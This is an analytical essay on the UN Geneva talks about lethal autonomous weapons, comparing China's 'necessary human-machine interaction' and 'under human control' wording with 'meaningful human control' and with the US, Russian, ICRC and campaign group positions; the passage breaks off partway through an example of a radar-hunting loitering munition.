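# China's "human-machine interaction" and "meaningful human control" in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

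## The Geneva talks and the origin of the two phrases

Since 2014 governments have met in Geneva to discuss weapons that can find and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Nearly all agree that people must keep some role in the use of force. They disagree about how to describe that role, and the wording could determine which weapons a future treaty affects. "Meaningful human control" came from a British campaign group in 2013, and many advocates of a ban want it written into law. China favours "human-machine interaction", though it did not invent the phrase.

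### The treaty and the veto

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 parties, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The talks began with three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016. In December 2016, a review conference set up a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), according to the *Final report* (CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties, 2017). Despite the name, the GGE is a meeting of states, represented by diplomats, though the Red Cross and campaign groups also attend. It discusses "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS.

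The group's mandate, reprinted in its report (Group of Governmental Experts, 2018), requires it to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus". Any party can therefore block a text, which favours wording that governments can read in different ways. Reaching Critical Will (2019), which monitors disarmament meetings, reported that in August 2019 the group argued over its report late into the night and still could not agree on how long to meet in the following two years. By September 2026, more than 70 states had backed the chair's draft as a basis for negotiations, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026). Despite that support, the parties failed in November to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

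### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition of LAWS is in dispute. Most proposals base it on a weapon's "critical functions", meaning selecting a target and applying force to it. A real case came before the GGE in 2018, an anti-tank artillery round whose description fits the SMArt 155 shell. The gunners choose a target area and fire. The round carries two munitions, each with heat and radar sensors that can scan a circle 200 metres across. If a munition detects a target, it attacks; otherwise it destroys itself. Nobody can call a munition back after release. The weapon had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two countries.

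Whether the round is an autonomous weapon depends on the definition, and delegations offered several in 2018. The round meets one of them, a system that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, but not another, which covered only unmanned systems "other than ammunition". Some delegations said the weapons under discussion did not exist yet, and others said armies already had them.

Soldiers and engineers often describe the human role in terms of a loop, the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot strike until that person approves. A person is "on the loop" if the weapon strikes by itself while the person watches and can stop it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) said that this kind of supervision requires enough time to intervene and a mechanism for doing so, such as a communication link. It warned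 that supervisors may still trust the machine too readily or lose track of the situation. Nobody is in or on the loop after the artillery round is released, and the loop terms leave out the choice a person made about where to send it.

### "Meaningful human control"

In 2011 a British Ministry of Defence doctrine note called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without consulting a human. The ministry said this would be "entirely legal" provided the system assessed the principles of the law of war appropriately. In March 2013, however, a British defence minister told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". *Killer Robots* (2013), a pamphlet published that April by Article 36, a British group that works on weapons law, compared the two statements. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly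 Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, credits Article 36 with coining "meaningful human control".

Article 36 objected that the phrase "human control" alone excludes almost nothing. Someone always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so a government could keep the minister's promise while using a weapon that picks its own targets. China also speaks of weapons "under human control", so the objection applies to its wording too. Article 36 asked instead for meaningful human control "over individual attacks", with three minimum requirements: the operator and planners need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting a target and the likely effects; a person must take a positive action to start the attack; and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

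At the first CCW meeting of experts, in May 2014, many states welcomed the idea as a basis for discussion, while others wanted more study. Speakers soon dropped the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR pointed out that this made it unclear whether people had to control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. It also cited the analyst Paul Scharre's observation that many existing weapons that cause no controversy would fail one set of minimum standards proposed at the meeting.

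Article 36 (2016) set out its reasoning more fully for the April 2016 meeting. It started from two cases that it considered unacceptable or inadequate. In the first, a machine applies force without any human control. In the second, a person presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates that they should, "without cognitive clarity or awareness". In Article 36's view, this person is in the loop but controls nothing of substance. The word "meaningful" was there to exclude both cases.

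Control in this account has four components:

- The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, so that its users know how it will respond and it is not prone to failure.
- The users need accurate information about the outcome they want, the place where the weapon will operate and the weapon itself, including which objects its sensors will take for a target.
- A person must exercise judgement and act in time, and a weapon that runs for longer may need some means of timely intervention.
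- Accountability must cover the commander and also the wider system that produces and maintains the technology.

These are matters of degree and depend on circumstances. Article 36 argued that, in any given environment, a larger area or a longer running time makes outcomes harder to predict and so reduces control. But a commander may understand a wide stretch of sea better than a small piece of land.

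The insistence on individual attacks has a legal reason. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, requires the people who plan or decide upon an attack to verify the objective, weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and cancel the attack in certain circumstances. One attack may include several strikes on several objects, so if a weapon roamed a wide area for days, a government might call everything the weapon did a single attack and let one decision at the start cover all of it. The duties would still apply, but people would judge the actual strikes only in the most general way. Article 36 wanted a requirement of control that would stop governments from stretching the legal meaning of "attack" like this.

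Critics called "meaningful" vague. Article 36 largely agreed but argued that this did not matter, because "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" would be just as vague until states worked out what those words required. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) called the group's own phrase a "placeholder". That is a fair defence of the adjective, but a state that accepts the phrase agrees that some level of human control is required without yet knowing what level. Human Rights Watch (2018) told the GGE that the ban should apply to weapons that lack meaningful human control.

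### "Human-machine interaction"

The phrase "human-machine interaction" was already in use in an established research field, so no campaign group had to coin it. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, pointed delegates to the field's extensive scientific and engineering literature. The phrase served as an agenda heading in the GGE, where item 6(b) in 2018 covered the part people play in using lethal force, along with "aspects of human-machine interaction" from the development of the technologies in question to their use.

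The chair, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, presented a diagram called the "sunrise slide" to organise the discussion. It marked the points in a weapon's life cycle where people interact with the system. The April version, in the Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018), had four points: research and development; testing, evaluation and review; deployment, command and control; and use and abort. By August the group had added political direction before development and assessment after use. The chair noted that national rules could cover all these areas, while international regulation might cover less.

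Gill's next slide listed the terms that delegations were using for the human role. It had four verbs (such as "ensuring"), six qualifiers (such as "meaningful" and "appropriate") and eight nouns, from "participation" to "decision". These combine into 192 possible phrases, including "ensuring meaningful human control". Meaningful human control was therefore one candidate answer in a discussion titled human-machine interaction.

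The broad heading covered a disagreement about when humans must exercise control. Some delegations argued that spreading human control over many stages does not dilute responsibility, because accountability applies at every stage. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots argued in *Retaining human control of weapons systems* (2018) that control applied only in design and initial deployment would not meet the duties that commanders have in each attack. Even so, the briefing shared the delegations' vocabulary and asked states to identify the "touchpoints" of human/machine interaction.

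That August, the United States submitted a working paper titled *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018). France submitted another under the same title, as listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Both took their titles from the agenda item, while China's own submission that year was titled "Position Paper". The American paper rejects "human control" as the focus of the talks, which shows how little the heading commits a country to. China is distinctive in how it uses the phrase.

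In 2019 the phrase moved from the agenda into an agreed text. The GGE had drawn up ten "possible guiding principles" in 2018. It added an eleventh in 2019, and the parties adopted them all that November. Most restate points few states would dispute. IHL applies fully to these weapons (a). Humans remain responsible for decisions on their use, since nobody can transfer accountability to a machine (b), and weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command and control (d). States must review the legality of new weapons (e), consider security and proliferation (f), and assess and reduce risks (g). They should consider whether the technology can help uphold the law (h), avoid describing machines as if they were people (i), and avoid hampering peaceful uses (j). The CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject (k).

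Principle (c) was the 2019 addition. Its full text, as reproduced in Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), is in the left-hand column here.

| Wording of principle (c), in order | What follows from it |
|---|---|
| "Human-machine interaction, which may take various forms and | No single form is compulsory, such as approval of each strike. |
| be implemented at various stages of the life cycle of a weapon, | Work in design or testing counts as interaction, as well as supervision in use. |
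| should ensure that the potential use of weapons systems based on emerging technologies | The verb is "should", as befits a guiding principle. |
| in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems | The scope depends on a term without an agreed definition. |
| is in compliance with applicable international law, in particular IHL. | The test is compliance with law that already applies. |
| In determining the quality and extent of human-machine interaction, | Interaction comes in degrees, and its quality matters too. |
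| a range of factors should be considered including the operational context, | The right degree can differ from one operation to another. |
| and the characteristics and capabilities of the weapons system as a whole;" | It can also differ from one weapon to another. |

Article 36 thought the principle useful because it ties interaction to legal compliance, but found that it gave little guidance and called it "only a placeholder" for "more substantial work elsewhere". None of the eleven principles requires "human control" as such; the closest wording is "human command and control" in principle (d). According to the chair's summary in the Group of Governmental Experts (2019), many delegations argued that compliance with the law required meaningful human control, but some questioned whether "human control" was a useful focus at all, and the group reached no shared understanding of it. Under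 a consensus rule, this disagreement was probably enough to keep the stronger phrase out.

France and UNIDIR have since given the weaker phrase, "human-machine interaction", different meanings. France (2021) read principle (c) as a duty to "retain sufficient human control" over partially autonomous lethal weapons throughout their life cycle, which is much more than its text requires. UNIDIR (2022) used the term more narrowly, treating human-machine interaction during use as one of three means of control, along with limits on the weapon's parameters and on the environment where it operates.

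### A field of activity and a threshold

The artillery round shows the difference between the phrases. It certainly involved human-machine interaction, because engineers designed the sensors, officials reviewed the weapon, and gunners picked the area. The same is true of a landmine or any other weapon that people design and use. One can ask how much interaction there was and how good it was, but the phrase alone sets no minimum that a weapon must meet to be acceptable. Principle (c) takes its minimum from IHL, so a weapon that fails the principle also falls short of a law that already bound its user.

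The round could fail a requirement for meaningful human control. Its defenders would point out that the gunners chose the area and that the sensors search only a small circle. A critic would reply that nobody can stop the munitions if civilians enter that circle. The two might never agree, since states have not agreed how much control is enough. But they would be arguing about whether the weapon meets the requirement, and under Article 36's proposal states should prohibit weapons that cannot meet it.

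A qualifier can close the logical gap between the two phrases, because a weapon can lack "sufficient interaction". China's formula includes such a qualifier, "necessary", and its force depends on what China counts as necessary and on who decides.

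## What China means by human-machine interaction

China's fullest paper on the subject is its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). The paper recommends "necessary human-machine interaction" throughout a weapon's life cycle but does not say how to judge what is necessary. It says countries should choose their own measures "based on their own national situation". China's condition for an acceptable weapon is instead that it be "under human control", a phrase China does define.

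### The papers before and after 2022

In December 2016, China objected to both of the leading English phrases, "human judgement" and "meaningful human control". Its *Position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016) called them "vague concepts" that could not replace a strict definition of the human role. China's position was otherwise close to that of the campaigners. It doubted that autonomous weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, and said that they could not make decisions about proportionality. It argued that national reviews of new weapons would not solve the problem, because they differ from state to state and are not binding. China therefore supported a binding protocol on the use of LAWS, modelled on the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers.

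China's position had shifted by April 2018. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) quotes from a new position paper in which China no longer backed a protocol and described LAWS by five features that few weapons would share. China now presented human-machine interaction as a safeguard against indiscriminate killing "caused by breakaway from human control". The chair's summary of that month's session of the Group of Governmental Experts uses the same unusual word, "breakaway", in a passage that names no speaker. The same passage says that "meaningful human control" and "human judgment" need more elaboration. If it reports China's view, as the wording suggests, then China had moved from dismissing the two terms to asking what they meant.

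A few days after releasing the paper, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a new protocol after all, to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) noted that China had never asked for this before, and added it to a list of 26 countries that supported a ban. But the delegation stressed that the ban would cover only use, so states could still develop, build and stockpile the weapons. On the same day, Kania points out, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, which a ban on use would not have covered.

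The phrase "necessary human-machine interaction" appears in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). According to Xinhua, the state news agency, China's disarmament ambassador Li Song called this paper the country's first proposal for regulating military AI. The paper lists interaction and control as separate duties. Under "technological security", weapons "must be under human control", and countries must try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. Under "research and development", countries should implement the necessary interaction throughout the life cycle, considering the combat environment and the weapon's characteristics.

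That second passage closely follows guiding principle (c), which countries had adopted two years earlier, but does not link the interaction to compliance with international law. China discussed legal compliance under a different heading and did not state a purpose for the interaction.

China added little after 2022. Its *Working paper* (2025), written for that November's meeting of the CCW's parties, is largely about landmine clearance and the state of the treaty. It contains neither "human control" nor "human-machine interaction", and refers readers to earlier papers, including the one from 2021. The English and Chinese versions differ in one line. The Chinese version, *工作文件* (2025), calls the CCW a platform for "regulating" (规范) the military use of these technologies, while the English version calls it a platform for "exploring and agreeing on possible recommendations". The difference probably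 means little, since both versions mention regulating military AI further down.

### The Chinese terms

Translation does not explain why China leaves out the word "meaningful". "Human control" in Chinese is 人类控制, and adding an adjective gives 有意义的人类控制, "meaningful human control". Chinese scholars use both terms. *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治* (Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su, 2023), a report on the coalitions that have formed around "human control", also uses 人类判断, "human judgement".

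Chinese officials refer to "human control" without the adjective "meaningful". In the Chinese Ministry of National Defense's *国防部:共同规范发展人工智能军事应用* (2023), the spokesman Wu Qian said weapons should be "always under human control" (永远处于人类控制之下). China's 2025 submission to the UN on military AI, *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, uses the plainer phrase "controlled by people" (由人控制).

*Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), a glossary by a working group at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), describes meaningful human control as "not an official military term" but a concept from scholars' papers. The group understands it to mean that people confirm the weapon's work at critical points, such as when verifying the target and just before the strike. The glossary takes its definition of human-machine interaction (人机交互) from computer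 science, where the term means the exchange of information between a user and a computer, including through speech and gesture recognition. That definition does not address who decides to fire.

The glossary does not bind the government. But if Chinese officials understand the terms as CISS does, accepting "meaningful human control" would mean agreeing that a person must confirm each strike, which neither of their own phrases requires.

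### Five features and two classes

In the 2022 paper China proposed a version of the two-tier approach, in which states ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. It called the two classes "unacceptable" and "acceptable". An unacceptable weapon has these features:

- **Lethality:** it carries a payload sufficient to kill.
- **Autonomy:** no person intervenes or exercises control "during the entire process of executing a task".
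- **Impossibility of termination:** once it has started, nobody can end the operation.
- **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Evolution:** it learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities further than people expect.

China wrote that the characteristics of unacceptable weapons "should include" these five, which makes each of them necessary. It then suggested that states "could consider" a treaty to prohibit weapons with "all of the five characteristics". The list is also "not limited to" the five. If a weapon must have every listed characteristic to be banned, adding a sixth would narrow the ban, even though the phrase sounds as if it would widen it.

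In China's scheme, an acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous but is "always under human control". This means that people can use it in a secure, credible, reliable and manageable way and suspend it at any time, and that it complies with the IHL principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution. Two paragraphs later, China requires the necessary human-machine interaction for "such weapons systems", along with training for those who develop and use them. The interaction is therefore a duty states have for weapons that are already acceptable, rather than a criterion for deciding which weapons are acceptable.

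Both definitions can be applied to particular weapons, including the artillery round that delegates discussed in 2018.

| Weapon | Unacceptable? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Has all five features | Yes | No |
| The same weapon, with a working stop command | No, because people can stop it | No, because it still kills indiscriminately |
| Nobody can stop it, but it reliably spares civilians | No, because it discriminates | No, because nobody can suspend it |
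| Picks its own targets lawfully, and an operator can halt it | No | Yes |
| The artillery round | No, because it attacks only what its sensors recognise | No, because nobody can call it back |

A weapon with a stop command therefore falls outside the proposed ban, however indiscriminately it kills. Only existing law, not the new treaty, would forbid its use. China also proposes no ban or regulation for a weapon that discriminates between military targets and civilians but that nobody can stop. China could reply that the artillery round is merely automatic, since it asked the GGE to distinguish automatic weapons from autonomous ones, but the paper does not define the difference.

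Two of the features, the "entire process" and evolution, are hard to apply. If the "entire process" of a task includes the order to begin it, no weapon is autonomous in China's sense, because somebody always gives the order. Evolution requires a weapon to learn from its surroundings, so a weapon whose software stays fixed after launch falls outside the ban even if nobody can predict how it will behave. China seems to have recognized the difficulty, because it called for more specific criteria on these two features.

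The acceptable class deserves more credit than critics usually give it. Engineers can test whether an operator can halt a weapon, but not whether control is "meaningful". China is also stricter on this point than Article 36, which did not require a means of intervention for every weapon. Read literally, China's condition would rule out a drone that keeps attacking after an enemy has jammed its radio link.

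It is doubtful that China literally means people must be able to suspend a weapon. In the same paper, China describes the main purpose of autonomy as reducing "dependence on human and external resources" and helping weapons survive on the battlefield. A weapon that works without outside help is most useful where communications fail, but nobody can suspend it there. In 2021 China asked only for "efforts" to ensure that people could suspend such weapons.

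### China's reasons

China argues against a single standard because weapons vary. A reconnaissance drone, for example, may be highly autonomous and harm nobody. China divides the "killing chain" into observation, orientation, decision and action, and argues that autonomy at some of these stages need not cause indiscriminate effects. It concludes that rules should vary with the setting and the degree of autonomy, and that general prohibitions could weaken countries' legitimate defence and even their right to use the technology peacefully.

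Most proposals for regulation already concern only a weapon's critical functions, so the example of self-flying reconnaissance aircraft, which few people want to ban, does not count against them. China's argument has more force against a rule that treats a system for shooting down incoming rockets like one for hunting people. In its 2022 paper, China asks the GGE to distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones, and weapons aimed at equipment from those aimed at people.

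China also holds that definitions must come before rules. In 2016 it called the definition of LAWS the "precondition" for discussing anything else, and in 2022 the "key" to negotiating practical measures. It argued that because civilian and military uses share the same technology, a broader discussion would raise more disagreements and make any outcome harder to reach. Gerald Mako, a Cambridge researcher, reports in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that in 2024 China supported a binding instrument only "when conditions are ripe", meaning after consensus on definitions and scope. Because the CCW works by consensus, requiring a definition first lets any state hold up the treaty by disputing the definition.

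The strongest criticism of China's position may be its own from 2016, when it said that national weapon reviews could not address the concerns about LAWS because they varied between states and had no binding force. The national measures it recommended in 2022 have the same two weaknesses. China's complaint about vague concepts also applies to its own term "necessary", at least until it says what is necessary.

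### Competing explanations

The ambiguity looks strategic to Kania. A ban on weapons with all five features would be symbolic and would implicitly legitimise any weapon that lacked one of them. Kania compares the features with the definition in a 2011 Chinese military dictionary, which describes an artificially intelligent weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. A weapon that distinguishes its targets is not indiscriminate, so China's proposed ban would not cover the type of weapon its own military had defined. Kania adds that the Chinese military treats international law as a way to constrain opponents, and that China may have wanted to pressure the United States and other democracies, whose publics care more about the issue.

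However, Kania does not expect China to deploy uncontrolled weapons. Its military values centralised command and is reluctant to give even its own people discretion, let alone machines. So China may be sincere when it talks about human control, even if the proposed ban would do little to restrict it.

Chinese diplomats reject the charge that the definition is narrow. In interviews for a study quoted in the forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons*, Chinese delegates to the GGE said that weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. That is a reasonable answer to people who think such weapons are science fiction, but it does not explain why a weapon without human oversight should also have to be unstoppable, indiscriminate and self-improving before states ban it.

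A better defence is that narrow bans are the kind states have managed to agree on. China's model, the protocol on blinding lasers, forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently. Zhu and colleagues observe that it still allows high-energy lasers for other purposes, such as attacking satellites, and they warn against treating it as proof that a complete ban on autonomous weapons is possible. But the protocol defines the banned weapon by its purpose, and an army could plausibly have wanted such a weapon. It is much harder to think of an army that would want a weapon with all five of the features China lists.

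Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, agree that China supports a legal ban while promoting a narrow understanding of what the ban would cover. They attribute this ambivalence to competing practices within China in the economy, science and technology, defence and diplomacy, each of which produces its own idea of how much control people should keep. If they are right, China's wording results more from several groups pursuing different aims than from a plan.

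*China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026), a survey of Chinese official, military and academic writing, also finds a strategic use of ambiguity, alongside a preference for ethical frameworks based on sovereignty and "the primacy of Party-led human control". The preference for sovereignty matches China's 2022 paper, which asks countries to observe "national or regional ethical norms". Party-led control could change how one reads the official phrase. Article 36 wanted someone to understand and judge each attack, whereas a leadership concerned with its own authority may care more about keeping the weapon under the chain of command, and a stop button serves that purpose well. In Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), the defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin similarly described human control of weapons as a way to avoid "technological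 runaway".

The papers don't show which explanation is right. The five features stayed almost the same between 2018 and 2022, and Mako finds the threshold unchanged through the GGE's 2025 sessions. Such consistency over seven years suggests a settled policy, but a compromise that no ministry wants to reopen would produce the same result. Other countries also benefit from vague terms. Zhu and colleagues, who drew on 21 interviews with members of national delegations, argue that the vagueness of "human control" lets all sides present different positions.

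### Whether China demands "meaningful human control"

Mako writes that China has "held to a clear line" in the GGE that autonomous weapons must stay under meaningful human control to meet the standards of IHL. The position papers do not support this. China dismissed the term as vague in 2016. In 2021 and 2022 it wrote "human control", without "meaningful", and in its 2025 working paper it used neither phrase. The words Mako quotes from Chinese statements are "always under human control", the official wording. Mako also quotes "appropriate" human involvement as China's own term, but China did not describe the human role that way in the 2021 or 2022 papers.

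A weapon can be under constant human control without meeting Mako's definition of meaningful human control, which requires people to keep enough oversight, judgement and accountability over critical functions, "particularly target choice and engagement". China does not mention the choice of targets when it explains human control. An operator who watches a lawful and reliable weapon select and attack a series of targets, ready to stop it, therefore satisfies China's definition without having judged any of the targets.

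Mako is right that China's scheme is in practice closer to supervision "on the loop" than to human approval of each attack. He adds that partial autonomy makes it harder to establish who is accountable for an unlawful strike, and that China reveals very little about its own weapon reviews. In its 2021 paper, China said that humans bear final responsibility and that countries should set up mechanisms to enforce it, but it left the design of those mechanisms to each country.

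## The terms other states and groups prefer

The United States, Russia, the Red Cross and the campaigners each describe the human role differently. Some of the differences among them, and with China, would change which weapons an army may use, while others are only differences in wording.

### The United States: "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The American wording comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not require a person to approve each target. The department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and the directive explains how officials may approve such a weapon.

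The United States prefers "judgment" because it thinks a person can have control without exercising judgment. In its 2018 paper on human-machine interaction, the United States imagined an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but reflexively presses a button to approve whatever strike the machine recommends. A machine may also serve people's intentions better by taking control from them. One US Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to fly into the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger passes. The US test is whether force carries out the commander's intention. Even a strike on an authorised target can fail that test, for example if the two sides agree a ceasefire after the commander approves the attack but before the weapon hits.

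"Appropriate" is deliberately flexible. Defences such as Phalanx and Patriot hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could, so the United States considers less human involvement appropriate for them.

The button example does little to weaken the case for the campaigners' phrase, "meaningful human control", because Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, had already ruled out such an operator. They would call this a lack of meaningful control and the United States would call it a lack of judgement, but both would find the arrangement inadequate. Their main disagreement is about who sets the required level. The United States sets its own, and in 2018 it argued against any new international standard on the grounds that technology would soon make one obsolete.

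Other governments therefore have no agreed minimum to hold the United States to. A defender of the US directive could answer that its procedures matter more than the word "appropriate". Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. They check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intends, and that it will stop or ask for instructions if it can't. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks do not need this review if they fire only at equipment.

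These are real constraints, but the American government can remove them by itself. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). A week later US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask what would offset the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement. The deadline passed in early September, but in early December the January 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version.

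### Russia: control in a form each state chooses

Russia accepts the term "human control" but rejects "meaningful human control". In 2024 it told the UN that the longer phrase had "no general relation to law" and led only to "the politicization of discussions". A year later it extended the objection to "context-appropriate human control and judgement", a version of the compromise phrase in the GGE's drafts. It also objected to "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability", although its own list of ways to exercise control begins with "increased reliability".

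That list has eight entries. Some would restrict a weapon in the field. These include limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, and a means of timely intervention and deactivation. Others apply long before or after any attack: testing, training operators, and supervising production and disposal. In its most recent paper, Russia repeats nearly all of them and adds that states decide on the forms of control at the national level, which need not include "direct control" (Russian Federation, 2026). Russia does not say how many of the eight a weapon needs, so a government could claim to control a weapon because it had built and tested the weapon well. China would count many of the same activities as human-machine interaction across the life cycle.

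Russia also argues that existing law needs no additions. It says that distinction, proportionality and precaution already apply to autonomous weapons, that states already have to review new weapons, and that the official who assigns a weapon its mission is responsible for using it. Russia adds that machines avoid errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state, so autonomy could protect civilians.

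In the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Gerald Mako disputes that last claim. Russian forces in Ukraine control short-range drones through fibre-optic cables, which jamming cannot disrupt, so the operator can see the target and call off the strike until the last moment. According to Mako, Russian operators have used such drones to hunt civilians. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, a 120 percent rise in casualties from the previous year.

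These attacks are strong evidence against trusting Russia's assurances, but they provide little evidence about autonomy because a person was steering. They also complicate the campaigners' argument, since an operator who deliberately kills a civilian may meet any standard of human control. Russia could also reply that existing law already forbids these attacks, and that a government willing to violate it would violate new rules too.

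A better objection comes from Russia's own 2026 paper, which calls a "unified and clear understanding" of how the law applies in practice "a necessary precondition for the States to fulfill their obligations". If states need that understanding and do not yet have it, the rules are not sufficient as they stand. Russia answers that states can reach this understanding through discussion and voluntary exchange, without a treaty. That is possible, but Russia also wants to keep the discussion in a forum where any one state can block the result.

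### The Red Cross: rules about targets and effects

The ICRC has told the UN that the need for control should guide a treaty "even if 'human control' is not explicitly included as a requirement". It prefers specific rules. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* describes the ICRC's 2021 proposal to ban unpredictable weapons and weapons that target human beings, and to regulate the rest by limiting the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use.

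The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August for the group's last session, applies this structure to the chair's draft. The ICRC wanted states to keep a prohibition on using LAWS whose effects in an attack they cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It said the draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations, but a treaty would need two further rules.

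One proposal would ban weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any others whose target profile represents people. The quoted words closely follow the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which the weapons covered by this ban would not risk serious violations. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target, and a machine would have to detect the change. The ICRC also fears that police forces would use these weapons and that armed groups and criminals would obtain them.

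The other rule would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. These do not become civilian objects between the time a weapon receives its instructions and the time it strikes. Many other objects are lawful targets only temporarily, because of how someone is using them. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon that received its instructions while the soldiers were on board might strike after they had left.

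Armies mostly use autonomous weapons within these limits already. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), they use them against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. In the same paper, the ICRC warns that these constraints are loosening.

People also make terrible decisions about whom to shoot, which is a difficulty for the ICRC. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes the author's experience leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that an enemy was approaching. Ramos authorised fire at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. If a machine could identify fighters more reliably than a tired platoon, banning it from doing so would lead to more deaths.

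Software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped, but Ramos wants it to inform the decision, not make it. Autonomy may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where little can confuse a sensor. In a city street, a person at a window may be hanging out washing or about to shoot, and Ramos argues that more data will not enable a machine to tell which. That prediction may prove wrong. If machines became much better at interpreting behaviour, the ICRC's argument based on the risk of violations would weaken, but its worries about policing and proliferation might grow.

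### The campaigners: meaningful human control in a treaty

In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), published in August, the campaign Stop Killer Robots called for a binding treaty with "cornerstone rules on meaningful human control" and a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch, a member of the campaign, has also called for a ban on weapons that lack such control. In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the GGE that people can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon only if they have meaningful control of it, and that a working understanding of how the weapon functions is a key part of that control.

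The campaign and the ICRC would ban many of the same weapons. But the campaign worries that the GGE has come to treat control mainly as a way to comply with the law, and says this plays down control's broader importance in the use of force. If a machine could apply IHL perfectly, the legal reasons for human control would be much weaker, but a campaigner could still object that nobody had decided that this particular person should die.

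"Meaningful human control" is vague enough for a government to adopt the phrase without changing much. In its defence doctrine, as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website, the United Kingdom promises "meaningful human control… through context-appropriate human involvement". It has accepted the campaigners' term on paper, but "context-appropriate human involvement" is about as flexible as the American "appropriate". The campaigners therefore want detailed rules as well as the phrase. Article 36 (2025) proposed a short treaty text of key rules from which states could develop "further operational content".

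A treaty would also have little effect if the countries that build these weapons stayed out of it. Stop Killer Robots, which counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, replies that countries that "still value international law" should go ahead without the others. The mine ban treaty is a partial precedent, since most countries joined it but the United States, Russia and China never have.

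### A weapon that hunts radars

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Suppose a commander sends one to search a 20-by-20-kilometre area for two hours. It listens for the signals of one type of enemy air-defence radar and attacks the first it finds. Its software does not change in flight. An operator can call it off by radio, but the enemy may jam the link. Tests have shown that it rarely mistakes anything else for that radar.

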